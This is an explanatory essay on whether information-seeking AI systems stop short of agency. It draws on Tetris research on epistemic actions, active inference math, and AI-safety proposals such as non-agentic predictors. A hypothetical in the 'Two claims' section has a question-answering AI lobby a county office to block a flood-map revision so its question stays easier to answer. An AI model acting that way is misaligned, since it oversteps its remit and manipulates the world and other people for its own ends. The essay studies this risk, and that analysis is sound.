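# Epistemic and pragmatic actions as a boundary for AI agency

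## The question and an example

Cognitive scientists distinguish epistemic actions, whose main function is to improve what the actor knows or can work out, from pragmatic actions, whose main function is to bring the world closer to a goal state. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio drew the distinction in 1994, and *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) illustrates it with a Rubik's Cube. Twisting one face changes the puzzle and may bring the solver nearer to a solution. Turning the whole cube over leaves the puzzle unchanged but reveals a hidden side, which makes the next twist easier to choose.

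AI systems take both epistemic and pragmatic actions. A system that books a flight changes something in the world, and it probably looked up a dozen flights first. Some systems only look things up. One might therefore hope to use the distinction as a boundary between AI agents and systems that act only to find things out. Some researchers want AI that is very capable without being an agent. Being able to look things up makes a system much more useful, and if this boundary is right, designers could add that ability without making the system an agent.

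### Agents, tools and designs without agency

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, define an agent as something that observes its environment and acts in it to achieve goals. On this account, agency comes in degrees and depends on how much a system can do in the world (its "affordances"), whether it prefers some outcomes to others (its goal-directedness), and how intelligent it is. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no affordances. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. Other authors use "agent" differently, and Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, finds that the terminology has not yet converged.

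Most current AI agents are built around a large language model, which produces only text and needs tools to affect the world. A tool is a function in other software, such as a search engine, a calculator or an email account, and the model's prompt describes when to use it and how to call it. As Weber explains, the model uses a tool by writing a tool call, a piece of text that names the tool and supplies the details, such as a search query. The surrounding software carries out the call and can return the result to the model as new text. In one common design, this cycle repeats until the model judges the task complete. The surrounding software also holds the passwords, so a developer can prevent a model from sending email by leaving out the email tool.

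The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) separates retrieval, which adds to a model's knowledge, from tool use in general, which can also let the model manipulate its environment. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools, sorts them by whether they permit perception, reasoning or action. Both classify tools by what they can do, which doesn't always show why a system called them.

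A non-agentic design for an AI system keeps the knowledge and reasoning of a capable agent but leaves out some other part of agency, usually the goals. The most developed current example is the Scientist AI of Bengio and colleagues. Given a question, its context and a candidate answer, it returns the probability that the answer is right. Computing such probabilities is the only "action" it can take. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the latest version, whose core is a Predictor that learns from a fixed dataset. Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people use its predictions, so the designers hope it will have no stake in what happens.

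The usual reason for wanting this is that almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and controls more of its surroundings. A capable agent therefore has reason to seek self-preservation and power even if its own goal looks harmless. Knowing more about its surroundings also helps with almost any goal, which suggests that the boundary may not be clear. Bengio and colleagues hold that a system poses this danger only if it combines affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, so removing any one of them would deal with most of the risk of losing control. They keep the intelligence, aim to remove goal-directedness entirely, and cut the affordances to almost nothing as a second line of defence. They expect the resulting system to be useful to scientists, and also as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm.

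Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Advanced nonagent* gives two standing doubts about any design of this type. Separating one aspect of agency from another may not be possible in practice, or removing that much agency may leave a system that is safe but useless. Bengio and colleagues concede something close to the first doubt. Anyone could turn their system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answers, and feeding back the results.

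The worry about usefulness is a reason to consider information-seeking. A pure predictor works from data that others have collected. If the data don't settle a question, the predictor can report its uncertainty and help people design an experiment to reduce it, but someone still has to collect the new data. An information-seeking system, which falls between the predictor and the full agent, can collect data itself, but it acts on its surroundings only to answer a question.

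### The flood-risk question

Suppose someone is considering buying a house near a river. The seller says the house lies outside the area that a once-in-a-century flood would cover, and the buyer asks an AI system whether this is true. The system has an information goal, which is to find out whether the claim is true rather than to make it true (for instance, by getting someone to build a levee). It could take any of these steps.

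- (a) It recalls what it learned in training about the town and the river. Nothing outside the system changes.
- (b) It sends a search query. The search company now has a record that someone is interested in this address.
- (c) It opens a page. The site's server logs the visit.
- (d) It runs code on downloaded data, say to compare the height of the house with past river levels. This uses computing time and leaves some files on a machine that its operator controls.
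- (e) It registers an account to read an engineer's report. The site has a new user, and somebody, presumably the buyer, is now party to its terms of use.
- (f) It emails a county office to ask. An employee spends time on the answer and learns that someone doubts the seller's claim.
- (g) It files a records request. The office may have a legal duty to respond, and its staff may spend hours in the archive.

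Every step is taken to get information, and most affect the world more than the step before. Running the code is the exception, since it may well disturb the outside world less than opening a web page does. The effects also differ in kind. Registering an account commits a person to something, and an email takes up the attention of someone who never agreed to help.

Only recall stays inside the system. *Position* (2025), a paper on when agents should call tools, draws its main distinction here, between uncertainty that a system can resolve by reasoning over what it already has and uncertainty that requires contact with something external. If the model has never seen a survey of this street, it cannot work out the height of the front door by thinking longer.

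The steps after recall improve the system's evidence in different ways, and Liu and colleagues offer useful terms for them. Searching, reading and asking acquire evidence that the system lacks. Running code on downloaded data transforms evidence by putting it in a form that shows what matters. Probing provokes a response that no existing source contains. Simulating the river under heavier rainfall would be a harmless probe. Probing people is less simple because, as Liu and colleagues warn, an inquiry can alter the behaviour it is meant to reveal. The email to the county could do this unintentionally. If an employee reads the question, rechecks the map and corrects an error, the official status of the house will have changed because a system asked about it.

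The same step can also serve different purposes. One email might ask an office whether a house is in the flood zone, and another might ask the office to take the house out of the flood zone. Each is a single call to the same tool and goes to the same inbox. The wording shows the purpose here, but it doesn't always, since people often ask pointed questions to get something done. Liu and colleagues conclude that purpose is not visible in an action's surface form. They would have a system record the decision it faces, its evidence before and after each step, and the change in evidence it expected. A boundary that depends on purpose needs something like that record, because a list of tool calls won't show which side of the boundary a system falls on. Sorting by tool doesn't help much either, since an email tool presumably counts as an action tool whatever the email is for.

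### Two claims

The proposal that information-seeking stops short of agency runs together two claims that are worth keeping apart.

The *classification claim* is that steps a system takes only for information, such as (a) to (g), do not make it an agent.

The *confinement claim* is that a system whose developers build it to take only such steps will not go on to take others.

The classification claim is about what the word "agent" should cover, and therefore which systems the usual arguments about agents apply to. The confinement claim is a prediction about behaviour, and someone could accept or reject it without having a view on what "agent" should cover.

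The classification claim can hold even when the confinement claim fails. Suppose that steps taken for information don't count toward agency. The system searches, reads, and writes to the county, and learns that the flood map is under revision, so any answer may be out of date by the spring. It then writes to the office again to press for the revision to be dropped, because it is easier to answer questions about a map that doesn't change. The essayist Gwern raises this general possibility in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*: a question-answerer can make its questions easier by simplifying or controlling the world they are about. Nothing the system did before the second letter made it an agent, so the classification claim survives, but the second letter breaks the confinement claim. That letter could also be described as ultimately for the sake of information, but a reading that broad covers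 nearly any action, and a promise that a system will act only for information would then rule out very little.

In the reverse case, the developers supply tools only for steps (b) to (g), a person reads each message before it goes out, and in ten years of use the system only gathers evidence, so confinement holds. Yet this system chose the county office over the engineer's report, waited for a reply, sent a reminder, and had a records request ready in case the reminder failed. It observed its surroundings and acted in them to reach a goal, which is all that the plain definition of an agent requires. By that definition, the system is an agent, as is a private investigator who only investigates, and the classification claim is false.

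The second case also shows that a system may stay within bounds either because it lacks the means to leave them or because it has no reason to. A system with only a search tool is confined mostly by its lack of means. An email tool can send any message, so from step (f) onward confinement depends on what the system is inclined to write, or on the person who reads the message first.

### Who comes close to holding them

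No author appears to have drawn the boundary in exactly these terms, though several have drawn one nearby.

Arcade, a company that sells tool-calling software, makes the most direct statement of something like the classification claim. It denies that systems which only retrieve documents are agents, because "Real agents take actions", such as scheduling the meeting instead of telling you about your calendar. This supports the claim less than it seems to, because Arcade's comparison doesn't clearly apply to the flood-risk system. In the basic form of retrieval that Weber describes, fixed code fetches the passages before the language model runs, so the model doesn't decide what to look up. Weber treats systems in which the model does decide as a separate, "agentic" form of retrieval, and the flood-risk system is of that form.

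Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, came nearer in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. The relevant part is reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Karnofsky distinguished a "tool" from an "agent" (a "tool" here is a whole AI system, not a function that a model calls). Both work out which action would score best on some measure. The tool then displays the result, as Google Maps displays a route, while the agent carries the action out. Some critics replied that a tool has to collect data to score its options, and that collecting data is already the kind of action an agent takes. Karnofsky answered that a tool treats its existing data as fixed. It could perhaps have a small, safe, predetermined set of steps for getting more, such as Google queries, and it would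 suggest any other steps to its users, with reasons. People could gradually relax that review as particular steps proved to work as intended. In the flood case, the tool would run the searches and then tell the buyer that a records request would probably settle the matter. This comes close to both claims, but Karnofsky relies on the short list and the human review. Karnofsky doesn't argue that a step is safe, or falls short of agency, because its purpose is to find something out.

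Others draw a stricter line, which most of the flood-risk steps would cross. *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* defines an oracle as an AI that answers questions and takes no other actions, and its first example of what else an agent might do is sending emails. Bengio and colleagues are nearly as strict. Their Predictor only predicts, and any agency that the whole system needs goes into separate code that people can audit. That code also calls the Predictor and possibly other tools, so a web search would come from that code. Their safety argument covers the Predictor but not agentic systems that someone builds on top of it.

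*From Recommender to Actor* (Rashid, 2026) comes closest in wording, separating "epistemic advice" from "performative action". Rashid's own essay about the paper, *When the Machine Starts to Act*, turns the test into four questions: whether the system can change something outside itself, whether it chooses the means, whether the consequences would be hard to undo, and whether the action matters for people, rights, resources, institutions or trust. These questions are about effects and control, so they divide actions differently from the distinction between epistemic and pragmatic action. A records request that ties up a county office for a week scores fairly high on them, although its only purpose is to learn something. Putting a reminder in the buyer's calendar is pragmatic but scores close to zero.

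Liu and colleagues apply Kirsh and Maglio's terms to language models, but they don't draw such a boundary. They treat epistemic actions as something agents do and should do more deliberately. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) likewise puts gathering information from multiple sources first among the tasks that call for an agent.

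## Epistemic action in cognitive science

The terms "epistemic action" and "pragmatic action" come from a study of people playing the video game Tetris. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, argued that some of the players' moves do nothing to get a piece into place. These moves are still worthwhile because they make it easier to identify the piece and decide where it should go.

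In Tetris, shapes made of four squares fall one at a time down the screen. The player can shift a piece left or right, turn it by 90 degrees, or drop it straight to the bottom. Completed rows disappear and score points, and the game ends when unfinished rows pile up to the top. The game speeds up as the score rises, which leaves less time for wasted keystrokes. Kirsh and Maglio chose it partly because, if people take detours to gain information even under this time pressure, they probably do so almost everywhere. Detours are also easy to spot, because every move takes the piece either closer to its final position or further away. An earlier account of the work, *Some Epistemic Benefits of Action*, mentions data from more than 30 people playing six games.

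### A model that decides before it acts

For comparison, Kirsh and Maglio wrote a Tetris-playing program, RoboTetris, based on the standard assumption that people work out what to do and then do it. It runs in four phases.

1. It forms a raw image of the screen, which contains lines, corners and colours but no labels for them.
2. It picks out the features that matter and groups them into larger chunks, which describe the piece and the uneven top of the pile.
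3. It looks for the best place to put the piece, by matching chunks of the piece to chunks of the pile and simulating the candidates.
4. It works out the shortest series of keystrokes that will get the piece there.

The program presses a key only after deciding where the piece will go. If people play this way, they should never turn a piece before making that decision, or turn it more than necessary. Pieces in this version turned only anticlockwise, so a piece with four distinct orientations needs zero, one, two or three turns. If it arrives in a random orientation and is equally likely to finish in any of the four, it should need 1.5 turns on average.

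Players turned pieces more often than that, and they also started too early. Turning was common by 400 to 600 milliseconds after a piece appeared. It occasionally happened within the first 100 milliseconds, when the piece was only partly on the screen and the player sometimes couldn't have guessed its shape.

One could try to save the model by letting the phases overlap. A player might act on a best guess about where the piece should go and change course if the guess changes, in which case the extra turns are false starts. Kirsh and Maglio reply that at 100 milliseconds the player has no guess to act on. They add that recovering from a false start takes up to three more key presses and between 75 and 750 milliseconds, so a well-adapted player would wait. Their first argument is hard to answer, but the second is weaker because it assumes that players are good at avoiding waste, and they may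 just be hasty.

### Moves that help the player think

Kirsh and Maglio propose that people sometimes act in order to think better. They formally define an epistemic action as a physical action that improves cognition by reducing the memory a mental computation needs, the number of steps it takes, or the chance that it goes wrong. Their everyday examples include leaving a key in a shoe as a reminder, sorting nuts and bolts before assembling something, and scouting unfamiliar ground before choosing a campsite.

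The simplest evidence concerns speed. A player can rotate a piece a quarter turn on the screen in as little as 100 milliseconds, whereas Kirsh and Maglio estimate that imagining the same turn takes 800 to 1,200. The estimate comes from a pilot test in which three players saw two shapes side by side and judged whether they matched or were mirror images. Players took longer to answer when the angle between the shapes was larger. The sample is very small, and the estimate also seems to include the time spent looking at both shapes and pressing a button. The imagined turn itself therefore probably takes less time. The gap is still large, and physical turning remains faster even if the player needs another 200 milliseconds to choose the key.

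The very early turns have a different use, which is to help the player identify a piece sooner. At medium speed a piece descends one square every 150 milliseconds, so a tall one takes about half a second to come fully into view. Turning it exposes the hidden part 150 to 300 milliseconds earlier. Some half-visible pieces look alike but enter in different columns, so in principle a player can tell them apart by position. Others look alike and enter in the same column, so the player has to turn the piece or wait. Players turned half-visible pieces more often when the column didn't help identify them than when it did. Yet nobody Kirsh and Maglio interviewed had noticed that pieces enter in different columns, so a move can apparently have an epistemic function that the person making it could not report.

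The clearest case is moving a piece to the wall and back before dropping it. Players did this before about 1% of drops, apparently to count columns and check that the piece was above the right one. The trip takes the piece away from where it is meant to go, so it makes no sense as a pragmatic move. It was also more common before long drops, where misjudging the column is easier. Intermediate players ordinarily dropped pieces from about 13 squares up, but from about 19 if they had gone to the wall first. For experts, the figures were about 16 and 20. This difference is stronger evidence than it looks, because the piece keeps falling during the trip, which by itself should make the later drop shorter.

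Players make both the early turns and the trips to the wall more often when they can learn more from them. The argument rests on this pattern over many moves because the purpose of a move can't be determined from a single keystroke.

In *The Benefits of Epistemic Action Outweigh the Costs*, Maglio, Wenger and Copeland (2003) tested whether extra views of a piece are worth the keystrokes. Fifteen students judged whether a piece would fit into a gap, sometimes after a preview of the piece, the board or both. They took 528 milliseconds on average with a preview and 673 without one. From the spread of the response times, Maglio and colleagues estimated that a preview raised "capacity" by almost 40%. Capacity is roughly the chance that a judgement not yet finished will be finished in the next instant. The gain was larger than the percentage that two extra keystrokes would add to the length of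 a trial.

The conclusion depends heavily on that measure. The plain saving is 145 milliseconds, less than the 500 or so that two keystrokes take at the average pace in the 1994 data (though the fastest presses took only 75 each). The experiment supports the idea that extra views help, but because the students received their previews without asking for them, it can't show that players turn pieces to get those views.

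### Changing the world to find something out

Epistemic actions in this sense are physical and work by changing the environment. Kirsh and Maglio distinguish them from shifts of gaze or attention, which robot-planning researchers had already begun to treat as actions. *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill* (Maglio and Kirsh, 1996) explains that turning a Tetris piece changes what there is to see, whereas moving the eyes does not.

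An action can therefore be epistemic and still change its surroundings. This hardly matters in Tetris. Kirsh and Maglio point out that players can rely on rotating a piece because the effect is completely predictable, with no hidden states and no other agents to interfere. The flood-risk example doesn't meet these conditions, because the county office consists largely of other agents.

Since the definition depends on an action's primary function, the same keystroke can be epistemic on one occasion and pragmatic on another, or serve both functions at once. For example, turning a piece in the direction it needs to go may also help the player recognise it. Kirsh and Maglio concede that it is often hard to prove which function explains a move, but hold that the two are logically distinct and that in some cases only an epistemic explanation is plausible. They don't offer a way to measure how much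 each function contributes. A boundary for AI agency that used their definition would therefore be least reliable for actions that serve both, such as pointed questions.

Kirsh and Maglio also propose a change to how planning programs represent a problem. A planner usually searches through possible states of the world for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to the goal. If a player moves a piece left and then back again, the board is unchanged, so an ordinary planner treats the two moves as wasted. Their planner would instead search over pairs of a physical state and an informational state. After the two moves, the physical state is the same but the informational state is different, and the planner can weigh the information gained against the time spent.

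The value of an epistemic action resembles the economist's value of information, as when someone shopping for a camera compares prices until another shop is no longer worth the walk. But an observer can estimate the value of visiting the next shop without knowing how the shopper thinks, whereas the value of turning a Tetris piece half a second after it appears depends on what the player is computing at that moment. Kirsh and Maglio conclude that a planner that uses epistemic actions needs a detailed model of its own perception, attention and reasoning. An outside observer also has to know what the actor was trying to work out before they can judge the value of a move.

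### Whether experts do more of it

If these moves help, one might expect better players to make more of them. Maglio and Kirsh recorded two beginners who practised for about 20 hours each, and counted as "extra" any move not on the shortest path from a piece's starting position to its final one. The one player whose details they report made extra turns in 4% of episodes as a beginner (an episode is the fall of a single piece), 5% at an intermediate stage, and 7% once he was an expert by the study's standard. Over the same period both players got faster, along the curve typical of practised skills.

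Maglio and Kirsh argue that the extra turns were not mistakes. Slips of the finger should affect all shapes equally, but extra turns were much more common for some shapes than others. If the player had been confusing pieces with their mirror images, extra turns should have been more frequent when only the mirror image would have fitted, but they weren't. The extra turns also came mainly when a piece reached its final orientation unusually early, at around 700 milliseconds instead of 1,100, probably before the player had decided where to put it.

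Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011), in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, reached the opposite conclusion from much more data ("complementary" is Kirsh's later word for these actions). They logged 173 games by 59 players, most of them at two tournaments held at a fan convention. The players ranged from near-beginners to one who scored over a million points in a single game. Since no log records what a player intended, Destefano and colleagues wrote five rules for picking out episodes that might contain a complementary action:

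- the player moves the piece both left and right;
- the player moves it all the way to a wall and then reverses;
- the player does this and finishes within three squares of that wall;
- the player turns it both clockwise and anticlockwise;
- the player turns it in one direction more often than it has new orientations to show.

By every rule, the best players made very few of these extra moves. No player with a score above 100,000 took a piece to the wall and back in more than 2% of episodes. The player in the million-point game never did so, and turned a piece too far once in 1,281 episodes. Moving a piece both ways and turning it too far became more common with skill among the weaker players, then less common among the stronger ones.

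That rise may reconcile the two studies. Destefano and colleagues estimate, from indirect evidence, that Maglio and Kirsh's players would have been in the bottom two of their five skill groups even after 20 hours. The two studies' measures are also similar. Maglio and Kirsh's pieces turned only one way, so an extra turn meant taking a piece past its final orientation and round again, and the rule about turning too far covers almost exactly those moves. People probably make more of these moves as they go from poor to decent, then drop them as they become very good.

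Destefano and colleagues propose that the decline occurs because people are indifferent between getting information from the world and working it out in their heads, and use whichever takes less effort. Practice makes working it out mentally easier. If so, the amount of epistemic action depends on how good the actor is at working things out mentally, and a lack of it doesn't show that the actor has no interest in information.

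### Telling purpose from behaviour

Destefano and colleagues stress that the five rules identify only episodes in which a complementary action was possible. In one of their examples, a player moves a T-shaped piece three squares to the right, then all the way to the left while turning it three times. The moves to the right don't contribute to the final placement, and it is hard to see what the player could have learned from them. The player probably just noticed a better spot, since the piece fitted more snugly on the right but completed two rows on the left. In another example, a piece goes to the right-hand wall and comes back three squares. A player counting columns could produce the same keystrokes as one who meant to leave the piece at the wall and then changed plan.

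This brings back false starts, the explanation that Kirsh and Maglio had argued against. It also limits what the 2011 data can show about experts. Changes of plan might rise and fall with skill in the same way, so they could account for the rise among weaker players. The steep decline is safer evidence, because if possible epistemic actions almost disappear, real ones must be rare too.

The problem is probably worse outside Tetris. *Transposing human action research to design* (2025) notes that in Tetris the best positions and the shortest path to them are clear in principle, whereas designers often begin without a well-defined goal. A system researching an open question may also have no shortest path from which to measure a detour.

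More encouraging results come from experiments on people watching other people. Croom, Zhou and Firestone (2023), in *Seeing and understanding epistemic actions*, filmed volunteers who shook a closed box to guess either how many objects were inside or what shape they were. Other people then watched silent clips and judged whether each volunteer was trying to learn the number or the shape. They were right 76% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and about 64% of the time when the box held the same objects in both rounds. In a follow-up, *Learning or doing?* (2024), the same group found that observers could also distinguish people trying to learn something about the contents from people trying to do something to them, such as shuffle them. When observers in *Learning looks different from doing* had to name the specific action, they tended to confuse it with another of the same kind, learning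 or doing.

Those observers could watch a human body move, but a language model acts mostly through text. Droop and Bramley (2022), in *Inferring epistemic intention in simulated physical microworlds*, come closer to the AI case. They showed 110 adults screen recordings of players moving simulated objects to find out either how heavy two of them were or what force acted between them. The observers identified the goal more reliably when the player had learned the answer. But in all of these studies, the person observed had one assigned goal at a time. Tetris players, by contrast, want both to identify the piece and to place it, and many of their moves could serve either purpose.

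### What counts as epistemic in the first place

Even with full access to a player's thoughts, the classification would leave room for argument. Destefano and colleagues don't accept that the very early turns are epistemic at all. By definition, they argue, an epistemic action makes a mental computation cheaper or more reliable, so there has to be a computation that the player could have done instead. No amount of thinking reveals the part of a piece that is still off the screen. Turning it early is therefore a precondition for planning, and Destefano and colleagues call it primarily pragmatic, because a good plan for placing the piece begins with finding out what it is. (In their version of the game pieces appear whole, so their data don't bear on early turns either way.)

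Kirsh and Maglio's wording allows both readings. They formally define epistemic actions only in terms of savings in memory, steps and errors. Elsewhere they describe these actions as uncovering information that is "hidden or hard to compute mentally", and their example of scouting for a campsite involves hidden information. On the narrow reading, most of what an information-seeking AI system does is not epistemic, because thinking couldn't replace it. Liu and colleagues use the broad reading, since they count searching and asking as epistemic actions.

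In *The epistemic/pragmatic dichotomy*, Loader (2012) makes a more general criticism, suspecting that the distinction itself is flawed because the two categories overlap so much. Epistemic and pragmatic actions may not be "types of action" in the same sense, and pragmatic actions may not be a type in any strong sense. The wall example shows why. Running a piece to the wall helps the player place it correctly, which helps them win. If a pragmatic action is one that helps to reach the goal, then running the piece to the wall is pragmatic, and so is nearly everything else a competent player does.

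Loader also warns that the term "epistemic action" stops being useful if it covers too much. It has spread well beyond cases like turning a Tetris piece. Wilutzky (2015), in *Emotions as pragmatic and epistemic actions*, applies it to emotions and sees some of them as ways of probing other people for important information.

### Two questions in place of one

Neth and Müller (2008), in *Thinking by Doing and Doing by Thinking*, had already proposed a solution. They think the problem comes from asking one question where there should be at least two, and from leaving the goal unstated. Someone playing Tetris in a laboratory is pressing a key, turning a piece, filling a row, getting a high score and earning course credit, all at once. Whether any of these is a means or an end depends on the goal being considered. Neth and Müller therefore classify actions only within a frame, which consists of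 an agent and one goal.

They then classify actions by what would count as success. An action is *theoretical* if success is a change in the agent's own mental state, and *practical* if it is a change in the surroundings. They also classify actions by their role. The action that achieves the goal of the frame is *focal*, and any action that serves as a means to it is *ancillary*. An ancillary action is *contingent* if the agent could have used some other means, and *necessary* otherwise.

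Turning a piece to identify it is a practical action, because it succeeds if the piece turns. It is ancillary to identifying the shape, which is theoretical, and identifying the shape is ancillary to placing the piece, which is practical. Epistemic and pragmatic actions appear to overlap because discussions of them switch between these actions without marking the change. On this scheme, Kirsh and Maglio's epistemic actions are practical actions that serve a theoretical one and that the agent could have replaced with thinking. That last condition is the narrow reading again, and Neth and Müller make it explicit.

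Applying the scheme to the flood-risk example requires a frame. If the agent is the AI system and the goal is to find out whether the seller's claim is true, the focal action is theoretical, because it succeeds when the system knows the answer. All seven steps are ancillary to that action.

| Step | It succeeds if | Type | Could thinking replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) recall | the system retrieves what it learned in training | theoretical | it is already thinking |
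| (b) search | the search engine returns results | practical | only if the system already knows the answer |
| (c) open a page | the server sends the page | practical | only if the system already knows the contents |
| (d) run code | the machine completes the comparison | practical, with a doubt | yes, more slowly and with more errors |
| (e) register an account | the site grants access | practical | no |
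| (f) email the office | an employee replies | practical | no |
| (g) file a records request | the office releases the records | practical | no |

Under the narrow reading, running code is the only step that is clearly epistemic. The system could compare the height of the house with past river levels without code, as a player could imagine turning a piece, but it runs code because that is quicker and more reliable. A search might also qualify if the system already has the answer and searches only to check it, somewhat like the trip to the wall. If Destefano and colleagues are right about the effect of practice, a more capable model might run code less often, but it would still have to write to the county.

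It is unclear how to classify running code because it is unclear where the agent ends. Neth and Müller allow that if something outside a person's skull is part of that person's cognitive set-up, manipulating it counts as a theoretical action. A notebook that someone always relies on might be an example. If the machine that runs the code is part of the AI system in this way, running the code changes only the system itself and should be classified with recall. Separating "internal" steps from "external" ones therefore requires first deciding what belongs to the system, and that decision looks partly arbitrary for software made up of a model, tools and temporary files.

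Most of the other steps are practical means to a theoretical end. A boundary based on purpose needs this description because it covers both the steps' effects on the world and the system's purpose in taking them, which is to know something. But the description holds only within the frame. If the goal is to help the buyer decide on the house, the whole inquiry becomes a means. If the goal is to get the house taken out of the flood zone, an email to the same office is a practical means to a practical end.

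Neth and Müller treat the choice of goal as a tool of analysis, and say that an agent need not have the goal that someone uses to describe its actions. That is reasonable for describing behaviour, but someone who wants to know whether a particular system is only trying to find things out needs to know the goal the system in fact has. That goal may differ from the one its developers wrote down.

Kirsh and Maglio's method suggests a partial check: varying how much the system has left to learn. Suppose someone gives it a recent official survey that settles the question. If it was writing to the county only to get the answer, it should write less often or stop. If it keeps writing at the same rate and has no reason to doubt the survey, it is probably trying to get something else from the county.

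## Epistemic and pragmatic value in active inference

Active inference offers a way to measure how much a given Tetris move contributes to the player's knowledge and how much to getting the piece into place. Kirsh and Maglio had no such measure. Active inference is a theory of perception and choice developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators, and researchers have applied it in neuroscience, psychology, robotics and machine learning.

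In active inference, an agent has a model of its surroundings that includes hidden states, which it can't observe directly, and the observations each state is likely to produce. ("Agent" here means whatever has the model and makes the choices, so using the word has no bearing on the classification claim.) The agent perceives by adjusting its beliefs about the hidden states to fit what it observes. It chooses between plans by comparing a quantity called expected free energy, favouring plans with low values.

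Active inference represents an agent's goals as a second probability distribution, in which the outcomes it wants are the likely ones, whereas an economist would give the agent a utility function. Parr and Friston (2019) explain in *Generalised free energy and active inference* that reward can then be thought of as the log probability of an observation.

### Deriving the two values

The split between epistemic and pragmatic value goes back to Friston, Rigoli and colleagues (2015), in *Active inference and epistemic value*. For a single future step, the expected free energy of a plan is

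$$G(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{Q(o,s\mid\pi)}\big[\ln Q(s\mid\pi)-\ln\tilde P(o,s)\big]$$

The symbols mean the following.

- $\pi$ is the plan, a sequence of one or more actions.
- $s$ is the hidden state, such as which arm of a maze contains food, and $o$ is an observation.
- $Q(s\mid\pi)$ is the agent's forecast of the state if it follows the plan, before it has seen the result.
- $Q(o,s\mid\pi)$ is its forecast of states and observations together, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over that forecast.
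- $\tilde P(o,s)$ is the preference distribution. The tilde marks it as a description of what the agent wants, not of what it thinks will happen.
- $\ln$ is the natural logarithm, which gives information in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

The derivation has two steps. The first assumes that the agent's preferences concern observations only. The preference distribution then factors into $\tilde P(o)$, which says how welcome each observation is, and $Q(s\mid o,\pi)$, which is simply what the agent would believe about the state after seeing that observation. Substituting this gives

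$$G(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{Q(o,s\mid\pi)}\big[\ln Q(s\mid\pi)-\ln Q(s\mid o,\pi)-\ln\tilde P(o)\big]$$

The second step groups the two terms about beliefs and leaves the preferences on their own:

$$G(\pi)=-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid\pi)}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,Q(s\mid\pi)\big)}_{\text{epistemic value}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid\pi)}\ln\tilde P(o)}_{\text{pragmatic value}}$$

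$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Here it is the logarithm of the ratio of each state's new probability to its old one, averaged over states using the new probabilities. It is zero if the observation doesn't change the belief, and it grows as the belief changes more. Epistemic value is the average of this divergence over everything the agent might observe, so it can't be negative. Pragmatic value is the average log probability, under the agent's preferences, of what it expects to observe.

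Both terms carry a minus sign, so minimising expected free energy means maximising the sum of the two values. For a longer plan, the agent adds up the scores of its steps. This is still the standard account. *Decision-Making in Repeated Games* (2025), for example, describes agents as seeking the plan with the largest sum of pragmatic and epistemic value.

### A maze with a cue

The usual illustration is a T-shaped maze with food in either the left or the right arm. Choosing the correct arm wins with probability 0.9, and choosing the wrong arm wins with probability 0.1. A win is worth +2 and a loss −2. A third arm contains a cue that reveals which side the food is on, and seeing the cue is worth 0.

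These worths are log preferences with a constant left out. A log probability can't be above zero, so a strict calculation would subtract the same amount from every outcome's worth, which wouldn't change how the options compare.

Suppose the agent thinks the two sides equally likely and scores one move at a time. The cue would take its belief in the correct side from 50% to 100%, a divergence of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Going left would teach it less. A win would raise its belief that the food is on the left to 90%, and a loss would lower it to 10%. Either shift is a divergence of

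$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}=0.368$$

A win and a loss are equally likely, so going left has zero pragmatic value, the same as going to the cue. The agent goes to the cue.

Suppose it already thinks left is 90% likely. Going left wins with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the pragmatic value is 0.82 × 2 − 0.18 × 2 = 1.28. Going left also provides some information, because a win would raise the belief to almost 99% and a loss would bring it back to 50%. On average, this information is worth 0.146 nats. The cue scores 0.325, less than before, because there is less uncertainty left to resolve.

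| Belief that food is on the left | Option | Epistemic value | Pragmatic value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | cue | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 50% | either arm | 0.368 | 0 | 0.368 |
| 90% | cue | 0.325 | 0 | 0.325 |
| 90% | left arm | 0.146 | 1.28 | 1.426 |
| 90% | right arm | 0.146 | −1.28 | −1.134 |

The agent now goes left. With these payoffs, it switches from the cue to an arm when it is only about 60% sure. Friston and colleagues describe the agent as maximising epistemic value until no information is left to gain, then exploiting what it knows. In this maze, it starts exploiting well before it has learned all it can from the cue.

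At even odds, an arm is much less informative than the cue, although the agent is equally unsure what it will see in either place. *Theoretical perspectives on active sensing* (Yang, Wolpert and Lengyel, 2016) gives a version of the formula that explains why. The information expected from an action equals the total uncertainty about the next observation, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the hidden state were known. Both options start with 0.693 nats of uncertainty. For the arm, 0.325 nats would remain if the hidden state were known, because even the correct arm fails one time in ten. A system that sought out whatever it could predict least would treat the two options alike, and could spend its time observing noise.

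### Classifying by value

The score for visiting the left arm is entirely epistemic when the agent's belief is at even odds, and about nine tenths pragmatic when its belief is at 90%. In both cases the agent makes the same movement to the same place and can see the same two results, and only its belief differs.

Writers on active inference sometimes sort actions into two kinds. *Action perception as hypothesis testing* calls searching for the cue an epistemic action and reaching the reward a pragmatic one. These labels suit a typical run through the maze, but the formula doesn't divide actions into classes. It gives every option both an epistemic value and a pragmatic value, which hold only for a particular set of beliefs and preferences.

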